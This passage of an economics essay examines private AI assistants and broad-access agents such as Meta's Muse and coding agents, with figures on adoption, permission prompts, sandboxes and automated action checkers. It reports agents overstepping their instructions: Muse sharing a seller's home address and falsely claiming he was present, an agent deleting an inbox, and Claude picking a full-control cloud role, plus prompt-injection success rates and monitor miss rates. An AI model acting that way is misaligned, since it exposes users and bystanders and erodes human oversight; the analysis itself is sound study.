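The buyer's condition suggests why. The original Blackphone came without Google's app store, so V was high, and f included moving to a new phone. Δp was hundreds of dollars for anyone who already had a working phone. Signal offered free encrypted calls and messages on ordinary phones. The Blackphone protected against more kinds of attack than an app could, but most buyers could not easily judge how much the extra protection was worth.

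### Three private assistants

Encryption is harder to apply to an AI assistant than to a messenger because a language model has to read a question to answer it, while Signal's servers can deliver a message without reading it. Proton, Marlinspike and DuckDuckGo have each found a different way to limit who else sees the question.

Proton launched its assistant, Lumo, in July 2025. It keeps no logs, doesn't train models on conversations, and stores chats under what Proton calls zero-access encryption, so only the user can open them later. The model still reads each prompt on a server while answering, so the user has to trust Proton not to copy it. In a forum discussion titled *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, one participant wondered why Proton had not adopted confidential computing as several rivals had.

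Lumo runs on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Earlier versions used fairly small ones, such as Mistral Small 3, according to TechRadar's *Lumo AI review*, so the loss of usefulness came mostly from the choice of model, not the encryption. That loss has since shrunk. Proton says the two versions of Lumo 2.0, released in mid-2026, score 127% and 250% higher than Lumo 1.4 on a general index of model ability. Thurrott's *Proton Announces Lumo 2.0* also reports Proton's claim that Lumo has gained 10 million users since launch, though this may include many who tried it once and left. The paid plan cost $12.99 a month at launch, according to TechNave.

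Marlinspike's assistant, Confer, uses confidential computing. The user's device encrypts a prompt, and only software inside a server's protected memory can decrypt it. Before sending anything, the device checks a fingerprint of that software, signed by the server's chip, to make sure the server is running the version Confer promised. This check is called remote attestation. Marlinspike says that even he cannot read users' chats (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

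Confer is free for up to 20 messages a day and costs $35 a month for unlimited use, as Dataconomy (2026) reports. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 at the time, so privacy carried a $15 premium. The average user in Zou's survey valued freedom from human review at $11.20 a month and keeping chats out of training at $2.97, a total of $14.17. On those figures, the average user would narrowly decline to pay that premium, while someone with highly sensitive questions would pay it. This assumes the two assistants are otherwise equal, but at launch Confer could not generate images or analyse documents, according to privacytutor's *The Signal Creator Just Launched an AI That Can't Read Your Chats*.

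Marlinspike has given only a hint of how many people use Confer. In a January 2026 post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything*, he recalled the early milestones in Signal's traffic, starting at one message a second sustained for a day, and said that Confer was now passing them. One message a second is 86,400 a day, which 4,320 people could send by each using all 20 of their free daily messages. Confer started small, though it may have grown a great deal since that post.

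DuckDuckGo's assistant, Duck.ai, removes the user's IP address from prompts before forwarding them to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies see the question but not who asked it, unless the question itself identifies the user. Duck.ai is free, and DuckDuckGo's $9.99 monthly subscription adds more capable models.

| Assistant | Protection | Monthly price | Sign of use | What it can reach |
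|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumo | Encrypted storage, no logs | Free or $12.99 | 10 million users gained in its first year or so | Chats, uploads and linked Proton Drive files |
| Confer | Confidential computing | Free or $35 | Early traffic only | Mainly the conversation |
| Duck.ai | Identity removed before forwarding | Free or $9.99 | No recent figure | Mainly the conversation |

All three are mainly conversational assistants, and their makers do not promote them as agents that send email or make payments from a user's accounts. Lumo has moved furthest towards wider access. Its Projects feature lets users link folders from Proton's storage service, according to Help Net Security's *Proton expands Lumo AI assistant with encrypted, project-based workspaces*. Version 2.0 added a memory that the user controls. Proton evidently thinks its customers want an assistant that has more information about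 them, provided that the company itself does not learn that information.

### How far confidential computing can be trusted

WhatsApp also uses confidential computing, for features such as message summaries. Before these features launched, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the system and found several flaws that broke its privacy promise, all of which Meta fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws the general lesson that attestation covers only what the fingerprint includes. For example, if the software reads a settings file that is missing from the fingerprint, an operator might alter the software's behaviour by changing that file, and the check would still pass.

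An audit like this is reassuring about the flaws it found, but smaller companies that can't afford one are still a concern. The digital rights group EFF is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that private messaging and AI still don't work well together. A summary feature sends the conversation somewhere besides the two phones, and one participant can turn it on without the other's agreement.

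Privacy from the seller can also interfere with safety. AI companies look for misuse by scoring what users do and sending the worst cases to human reviewers, a practice Marlinspike calls mass surveillance. He would rather use narrow models to check the general models for bad tendencies. Such checks could perhaps run inside the protected memory, but a company that sees no conversations will still find it harder to notice when attackers start hijacking its agents.

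### Hiding data and limiting actions

None of these techniques limits what an agent can do. Even if Shane Mac's finance agent had run entirely on confidential computing, it could still have posted his bank balance to his company's Slack.

A product can hide data from its seller with almost no loss to the user. Signal's address-book matching, for example, gives users the same feature, and Signal pays for the extra servers and engineers. Most of Lumo's and Confer's customers may therefore want an assistant that can do everything while hiding their data from the seller, rather than an agent that takes less access.

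Agents also weaken encryption, because a phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an assistant that can see the screen can then read it. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Whittaker calls agents with this kind of access a backdoor to private data. In November 2026, Signal began blocking Apple's and Google's assistants from reading its chats on screen, according to *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* (Cluley).

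This is a real limit on access. Someone who arranges a dinner on Signal can no longer ask the phone's assistant to read the chat and put the date in the calendar. Signal's users are unusually likely to accept this inconvenience, and Signal has no assistant of its own to promote. The limit also protects the other people in the chat, who never agreed to let an assistant read their messages. Their losses are part of ΔL in the buyer's condition, but the assistant's user has little reason to count them.

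### Routes to survival for an agent

Nonprofit funding kept Signal running, but the same money would support fewer users of an AI agent. Signal spends between 38 and 54 cents per monthly user per year. If running an agent cost a hypothetical 50 cents per user each month, 70 million users would cost $420 million a year, eleven times Signal's budget. Cheaper models would help, but a nonprofit agent would probably need either a much richer founder than Acton or far fewer users.

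A paying minority looks more promising. Suppose that a free user costs 50 cents a month to serve, while a subscriber costs $5 and pays $12.99, as Lumo's subscribers did at launch. The remaining $7.99 covers about 16 free users, so the company breaks even on its running costs if about 6% of users subscribe. That doesn't seem impossible, since 18% of AI users in Zou's survey said they had at some point paid for a plan with better privacy. But those people gave up little usefulness, and fewer than 6% of users may pay for an agent that can do less.

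The WhatsApp route reaches far more people, and Marlinspike is trying it again. He is working to build Confer's technology into Meta AI while Confer stays independent. Meta plans confidential computing for its agent, Muse, as well. Large firms can adopt this kind of privacy without removing features from their products, and some limits on access could spread in the same way. An email service could give every agent a key that opens one folder and expires within the hour, and few users would notice. A rule that agents may draft messages but never send them would spread much less easily, because firms that sell broad-access agents would have to give up part of what they advertise.

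## Meta's Muse, a broad-access agent that found users quickly

Meta, which brought Signal's encryption to billions of people through WhatsApp, also runs one of the first broad-access agents for a mass market. It launched the agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. Users message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and haggle for them. Within three months, people had downloaded it at least 26 million times.

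Muse's quick uptake is weaker evidence than it seems that people will readily give an agent wide access. The published figures include no comparison with a similar agent that takes less access, and they don't show how much access Muse's users gave it.

### What Muse can reach

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated by software. The machine holds a web browser, the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. Just before the launch, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that Muse would manage email and track spending in bank accounts. Muse also draws on Meta's other products, so it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. For each purchase, the payment service Link issues a single-use card number.

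Muse can use stored passwords but cannot read them. An attacker who took control of Muse could not make it reveal a password, but could still try to make it do whatever that password allows.

A second agent on the same machine, called Sentinel, controls what Muse does on the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. They can also limit a permission to a single task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. These controls are close to the security ideal of least privilege, and a careful user could use them to make Muse a fairly low-access agent.

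Muse still counts as a broad-access agent because of what Meta wants it to become. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", which would require more than an hour's access to one folder.

Muse normally asks before it sends an email or buys something. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving without reading, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. The extreme version of this is an "always allow" option, where the user grants a permission once and Muse stops asking. This lowers f, the effort of approvals in the buyer's condition, but it also removes a chance for the user to notice a mistake.

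### What Meta can see

Meta can use people's conversations with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. Most probably won't, judging by how people used Apple's old Limit Ad Tracking switch. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. The privacy group EPIC is unconvinced, and its *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* treats the agent as mainly a way to gather personal data.

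Meta promised a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". The promise implies that Meta can technically look inside the standard version. Some information has also reached people outside the machine. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) describes a test in which Meta passed some of Muse's phone calls to human callers.

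Meta chose to launch without the confidential version, so it presumably did not expect to lose many users by delaying that version, and so far it seems to have been right.

### Ten million downloads in forty days

Muse began slowly, with more than 83,000 downloads on American iPhones in its first few days (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). By 1 October it had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*).

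Most of the later figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Muse passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done. About 2.5 million people used it on 16 October, or roughly one for every four downloads.

In their own first 40 days, ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million American downloads, Grok's 500,000 and Claude's 200,000, according to 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a Japanese report on the same data. But ChatGPT had about 15 million downloads worldwide in that time, while Muse, which was available in few countries, had 10.9 million by about 20 October.

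Sensor Tower's figures for early December are higher still. 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a Chinese report, puts recent downloads at about 510,000 a day, up from 260,000 a day in the first month. Most of the growth came from abroad. Muse is now available in eight countries, and about 70% of recent downloads came from outside the United States. That leaves roughly 153,000 American downloads a day, about 40% fewer than in the first 40 days, perhaps because many of the Americans who wanted to try Muse already have.

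Retention, the share of people still using an app some days after installing it, has improved a lot.

| Time since installing | Muse, autumn | Muse, 4 December | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 45% | 19% | 43% |
| 14 days | 23% | 37% | 16% | 38% |

After two weeks, people are about as likely to be using Muse as Facebook. Some of the improvement may come from users in the new countries, who may differ from the Americans who tried it in September.

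### What the figures measure

Meta paid heavily for this growth. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta spent 39% of its American advertising money on Muse in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. These shares don't show the dollar amount, but Muse also rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by the number of ads people saw. Meta could also promote Muse inside its own apps. The last app to reach 10 million American downloads as quickly was Meta's Threads, in 2023. A company with billions of users can evidently get many people to install a new app, whatever access the app requires.

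Advertising explains downloads better than retention. If anything, heavy advertising should lower retention by attracting people who are only mildly curious. But Muse also sends users messages they didn't ask for. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes an internal post in which a member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts were meant to engage people between sessions. Some people may therefore come back because Muse messaged them rather than because they found it useful.

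The larger problem is that Sensor Tower compared Muse with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which most people use as chatbots, mostly to ask questions. Muse's higher retention therefore suggests that people like having an agent do things for them. A low-access agent would also do things for them, though fewer, and the comparison did not include one.

Downloads and retention also don't measure how much access users grant. Someone who opens Muse every day to ask about the weather counts as a returning user, just like someone who has connected a bank, a mailbox and a calendar. Among users who let Muse read their email, the share who also let it send email would be far more useful to a company planning a low-access agent.

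The tasks people describe give some idea of what such an agent would lose. According to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), users said Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, negotiated a lower internet bill, returned products and dealt with unpaid parking tickets. All of these tasks need access to something private, but few need much of it for long. An agent can find forgotten subscriptions by reading some bank statements once, and it needs only one website to cancel a subscription. An agent that could never act on an account would lose nearly all of this work, but one that got access for each task and gave it up afterwards could do most of it, so V might be small if the engineering were good.

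Price is a harder problem for a smaller rival. Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and it shows no ads. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If that means taking a share of purchases, Meta will gain more from an agent that can pay for things than from one that can't. Meta can also afford to wait for the income, whereas a start-up that had to charge $5 a month would give buyers another reason to choose Muse.

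### A keyboard for sale

The best-known accident with Muse happened in late September to Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto. Robb listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Muse deal with the buyers (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

When Robb connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, he chose "always allow", which let Muse answer messages without asking him each time. The profile contained his pickup address. Muse accepted a buyer's offer and, when the buyer asked where to come, gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale.

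Robb and the buyer later made amends. David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, said the company's review had found no breach of its privacy controls, EconoTimes reports. That is probably true, since Robb had tapped once to let Muse answer messages. The same tap also let Muse agree to a sale and share his address, but Robb thought of those as separate decisions and had expected it to check with him first.

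The buyer did not have to trick Muse. Meta's own guidance for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, addresses this sort of danger, though mainly with prompt injection in mind. The rule bars an unsupervised agent from the same combination as Parkinson and colleagues' lease system: untrusted input, private data and a way to act on the outside world. On Marketplace, Muse had the buyer's messages, Robb's address and the power to reply, and "always allow" had removed the human check on what it did.

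A narrower permission would have inconvenienced Robb very little. Suppose the sale involved ten messages. Approving all of them would have been tedious, and he might have stopped reading them by the fifth. If Muse had been free to discuss the keyboard but had to ask before agreeing to a meeting, he would have seen one request, when the risk to him rose sharply. This limit would not have prevented every mistake. On another item, Muse appeared to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

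### Learning the cost afterwards

Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but said he expects agents to improve and would consider turning it back on. Meanwhile, he has been testing Grok Bot, the agent that posted Shane Mac's bank details in his company's Slack. Robb reviews technology for a living, so his choices may not be typical. Still, the stranger at his door made him more careful with Muse without making him give up on broad-access agents altogether.

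Robb's θ, the share of his own risk that he noticed, was low when he tapped "always allow" and much higher a day later. But the benefits of access are obvious from the start, because a cancelled subscription shows up on the next bank statement. Most users will not have Robb's experience for a long time. If, to use an invented figure, one user in 100 had a noticeable accident each month, 97% of users would get through their first three months without one and would reasonably conclude that Muse was safe.

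People also can't learn about access by trying it and then changing their minds. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent given access to a credit card can take in the full transaction history within seconds. The user can cancel its access later, but the agent has already seen the data. Even if Robb disconnected Marketplace, the buyer would still know where he lived.

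People might learn from publicity with less harm than from accidents, but the warnings about Muse did not drive users away in large numbers. Robb's posts spread widely, and security experts warned against Muse from the beginning. Patrick Wardle, co-founder of a Mac security nonprofit, advised people not to install it. Muse's retention still rose throughout the autumn, though it might have risen faster without the bad news.

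### Other people's messages

Third parties also bear losses, because much of what an agent reads was written by someone other than its user. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent with inbox access also reads what friends and family have sent, even if they never agreed to it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that people who don't use Muse can't opt out of its memory.

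The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the monitoring is "entirely opt-in" and requires users to turn on two settings. Aten said he had turned on neither. Apple has since announced new controls on what agents can read on a Mac.

In November, complaints came from Meta employees who were testing Muse. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes their internal posts. Muse reminded one woman to answer a Signal message from her sister, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that his Android phone had let Muse see notifications by default. Meta's spokesperson told reporters that Android users have to opt in to this and that employees have different versions from the public's,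 so both accounts could be accurate.

Another employee, who had been asking about the tides for fishing, received two bank balances, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. The out-of-context messages turned out to be hallucinations, so nobody's balance had leaked, but the employee could not tell an invented balance from a stranger's real one. The hidden-quality problem thus persists even after something has visibly gone wrong. Users may blame a harmless error on excessive access, or dismiss a real leak as another hallucination.

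### OpenAI's dots and OpenClaw

OpenAI introduced always-on agents, called dots, around the end of September. They work with ChatGPT and with workplace services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams and, like Muse, run on dedicated computers in the cloud. Users can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Grantham-Philips adds that users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, although their rights depend on where they live. The memory setting is useful, but it would not prevent a dot from sending the wrong message in Slack.

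OpenClaw, the open-source agent that booked the gym class, came from outside the large companies and became popular with programmers in early 2026. WIRED's *I Loved My OpenClaw AI Agent-Until It Turned on Me* describes a program for a home computer that stays on all the time. To use everything it offers, the owner has to connect a browser, email, chat services and files. Its users were thus choosing to give it nearly full access to their digital lives, and many must have understood the risk better than most people would.

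Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI division, gave OpenClaw access to her email and then had to rush to stop an agent from deleting her inbox. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. If someone whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend could misjudge what an agent would do with her email, a label explaining the risks may not help a typical buyer much.

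| Agent | Where it runs | What it connects to | Ways to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A private machine in Meta's cloud | Email, shopping, payments, Meta's own apps and other services | Read or send permissions, limits by task or time, approval requests |
| Dots | A dedicated machine in the cloud | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams and other services | Separate memory from ChatGPT, deletion on request |
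| OpenClaw | Usually the owner's computer | Browser, email, chat and files | Largely up to the owner |

OpenClaw had no large advertising budget, yet it shows that some people want agents with broad access. But it had not caught on with the wider public by the time Muse appeared, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). Muse was free, much easier to set up, far better advertised and came with more protection. Any of these could explain why it spread further, so its success can't be credited to access alone.

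### Restraint as a selling point

Meta emphasised safety when it launched Muse. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) says the company is betting that people will adopt agents more willingly if they find them simple and trustworthy. Meta must therefore think that buyers care somewhat about risk. But it doesn't ask them to accept an agent that does less. It sells a broad-access agent and adds protections, which include a separate machine, hidden passwords and a second agent that checks the first.

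This makes things harder for a company that does limit its agent's access. If both products carry the label "secure", buyers may not realise that one has far less access than the other. The low-access agent would then be at a disadvantage on features, and buyers would not credit it for being safer, even if it was.

Some people would probably still buy a limited agent. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he would love to have an agent order things and pay his bills. But he doesn't trust Muse or dots with his email, bank details or health records, so he goes without an agent. For people like him, V is negative, because they have no broad-access agent to give up and a limited one would do more for them than none. A seller could begin with these people, much as DuckDuckGo did with those who distrusted Google.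 Nobody knows how many there are, and security experts are a poor guide to everyone else.

Private assistants such as Lumo and Confer offer little help in estimating the number, because their selling point is privacy rather than limits on what an agent does. Muse could provide better evidence, since users can already restrict its access by choosing read-only email and short-lived permissions. Meta could make those settings the default for a random group of new users and measure how many loosened them, how many had accidents and how many were still using Muse a month later.

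Other companies may narrow the gap between broad-access and low-access agents by blocking both. Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site, and JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said the bank won't allow agents into customers' accounts to act for them. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. If blocks like these removed half of the broad-access agent's extra tasks, the buyer in the invented example would switch to the low-access agent, just as under a ban on bundled permissions. The effect may not last, though, because Meta and OpenAI are better placed than a start-up to negotiate access.

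## Coding agents and the companies that buy them

Muse's users can approve actions one at a time or tap "always allow". Programmers face the same choice far more often, because a coding agent may ask them dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build on its Claude models. Coding agents are therefore a good place to see how people treat permission prompts once they are used to them. Many buyers are companies, which bear more of the losses an agent causes than a private user does and employ people to assess those losses.

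### How a coding agent asks

A coding agent works on a folder of source code, often on the programmer's own computer. To fix a bug, it might read a dozen files, edit two of them, and run commands that install a missing package and test the result. Most of the danger comes from the commands, because a single one can delete files outside the project or send a stored password to a stranger, and the finished code may show no trace of either.

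Anthropic's Claude Code originally dealt with this by asking for approval before it changed a file or ran any but a few harmless commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025). It could read files freely. The agent could still do everything, so V in the buyer's condition was close to zero, and the whole burden came from f, the effort of answering its requests.

The programmer also has to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

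### Why repeated prompts stop protecting anyone

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them.

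A better test is whether people catch a bad command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The published counts give this breakdown:

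| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures while it was promoting auto mode. The testers were also probably less careful than programmers at work, because they had no projects of their own at stake. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes don't explain why the testers paid less attention as they saw more prompts.

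*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may simply hear about more incidents, but the result suggests that warnings may not make people read approval prompts.

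Many people eventually let coding agents work without asking for approval. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in afterward works for a bad design choice, which a programmer can reverse, but less well for a leaked password.

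Some users keep permission prompts on but write rules that make most of them pointless. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule such as "always allow Python". Such a rule sounds narrow, but a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge, so at least six involved both problems.

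The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, recommends in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents ask for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that prompts which people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". An agent that asks about everything may seem to have little access, but after a few weeks its user has often given it broad access.

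### A boundary in place of questions

A sandbox replaces many of the permission prompts with a fixed boundary. In the version that Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025, the agent's commands could change files only inside the project folder and could connect only to approved internet addresses. Commands within those limits ran without a prompt, and the programmer got one if the agent needed something outside them.

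The two limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with free internet access could send out any secret key it could read, and one that could change files anywhere could tamper with the system to give itself internet access. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, or about 17 minutes in total. Cutting the prompts by 84% would reduce that to less than three minutes. The remaining prompts also deserve more attention, because each one concerns something outside the boundary.

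This matters commercially because less access can make the product better. In the invented example, choosing low access cost the buyer $6 in lost tasks and $2 in effort, while the buyer noticed $6 worth of added safety. If a sandboxed agent instead saves $3 of effort compared with a broad-access agent that keeps asking for permission, the net cost falls from $8 to $3. That is less than the $6 safety benefit, so the buyer chooses the sandboxed agent without having to become more worried about risk.

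Developers seem willing to give agents more autonomy in return for tighter limits. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would make them do so, developers asked for firm limits, visible actions or changes the user could undo in more than half of their answers. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues in *How we contain Claude across products* that a tight boundary lets users relax their oversight. It adds that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change it.

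Sandboxes have drawbacks, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the wider network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only the commands the agent runs, not its file-editing tools or its connections to other services.

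The idea carries over only partly to consumer agents, mainly because they connect to other services. A coding agent can do most of its work in one folder, but an email agent has to reach the mailbox and other people. Anthropic tells users of Cowork, its agent for office work, that isolation limits where code runs but not what Claude reads or does through connected apps. Muse already runs on an isolated machine, but it still gave out Robb's address.

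### What the leading agents do by default

A sandboxed agent takes less effort to use than one that keeps asking for permission, but a broad-access agent that never asks is just as easy to use. Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and on 14 August began making it the default for individual and Team subscribers.

In auto mode, Claude carries out actions that the checking model classifies as safe. The model blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the programmer's own environment, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the programmer has to approve actions again.

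The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. This is close to granting access task by task, except that a model enforces the limit using its judgment.

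That judgment is sometimes wrong. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of the 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing actions on critical systems themselves. By contrast, keeping passwords out of a sandbox ensures that none can leak from it, however badly the model behaves.

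| Product | Starting arrangement in autumn 2026 | Main limit on access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual and Team plans | A model checks actions | The checker's judgment |
| Claude Code, Enterprise plan | The user approves file changes and commands | The user's attention |
| Claude Code on the web | Each session runs in a cloud sandbox | No code-hosting passwords inside the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork on a desktop | Code runs in a virtual machine | Only the folders and apps the user connects |

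OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic checker, called Auto-review, and a Full Access mode without one. The coding tool Cursor has a setting with the same name. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak justify Cursor's version much as Anthropic does, by arguing that people stop reading the prompts after seeing enough of them.

These checkers add different amounts of protection. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without a checker and never with auto mode, so Claude's own resistance stopped nearly all of the attacks. The test used July 2026 versions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

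Anthropic had offered a sandbox for ten months when it made auto mode the default. Users can combine the two, but most will never change the default, and there Anthropic chose to leave the agent's access largely intact and supervise how the agent uses it. The company evidently thought that maintaining a sandbox would put off more users than the remaining risk would. Other sellers may well decide the same, which makes the sandbox a weaker commercial argument for less access than the 84% figure suggests.

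### Predicting what a user would allow

Prompts would also be less tiring if software could answer some of them as the user would. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the study that asked 203 American adults what an imaginary assistant could share, also tested whether software could do this. Participants' answers varied by person and by context. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive that held passport scans and visas.

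The differences followed patterns. Many participants answered consistently within one area of life, and nearly 70% of pairs who saw the same requests agreed on at least 60% of the data types. To use these patterns, the researchers gave a language model each person's past choices and some facts about them, and combined it with a second system that looked for people with similar histories, as a film service does when it recommends what similar viewers liked.

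Together, the two methods matched 85.1% of people's decisions. People allowed 5,244 of the requests in the test data and refused 2,319, or about 69 and 31 in every 100. Out of 100 requests, the software would wrongly share data in about five and wrongly withhold it in about ten. If it acted only when it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer about 74 out of 100.

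The real reduction in prompts would probably be smaller. More than half the time, participants chose one of the two answers that told the assistant to ask again next time, and the test left those cases out. If the assistant did ask again, the cautious setting would remove only about 12 prompts in every 100, far fewer than the sandbox did.

New users would be harder still. Without past decisions, accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly worse than saying yes to everything (69%). A history of one to four tasks raised it to 77.7%. *PrivacySIM* found a similar weakness across five studies of privacy choices. The best of nine models matched only 40.4% of people's answers when given their backgrounds, experience and stated attitudes but none of their earlier decisions.

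Accuracy here measures agreement with the user, so an accurate prediction can still be unsafe. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data 78.2% of the time. Software that copied their choices perfectly would overshare just as often. Predicting users' choices could therefore make a cautious agent less annoying, but it would not make a trusting user's agent more cautious.

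### What a company stands to lose

A company differs from Robb in s and θ, the two terms that weaken the buyer's side of the condition. If an agent deletes a database or leaks source code, much of the loss falls on the company that chose the agent, so s is high. The company may also have a security team that looks for such risks, which raises θ. In the invented example, raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 and θ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the safety benefit that the buyer counts from $6 to $14.40, which exceeds the $8 cost of choosing low access.

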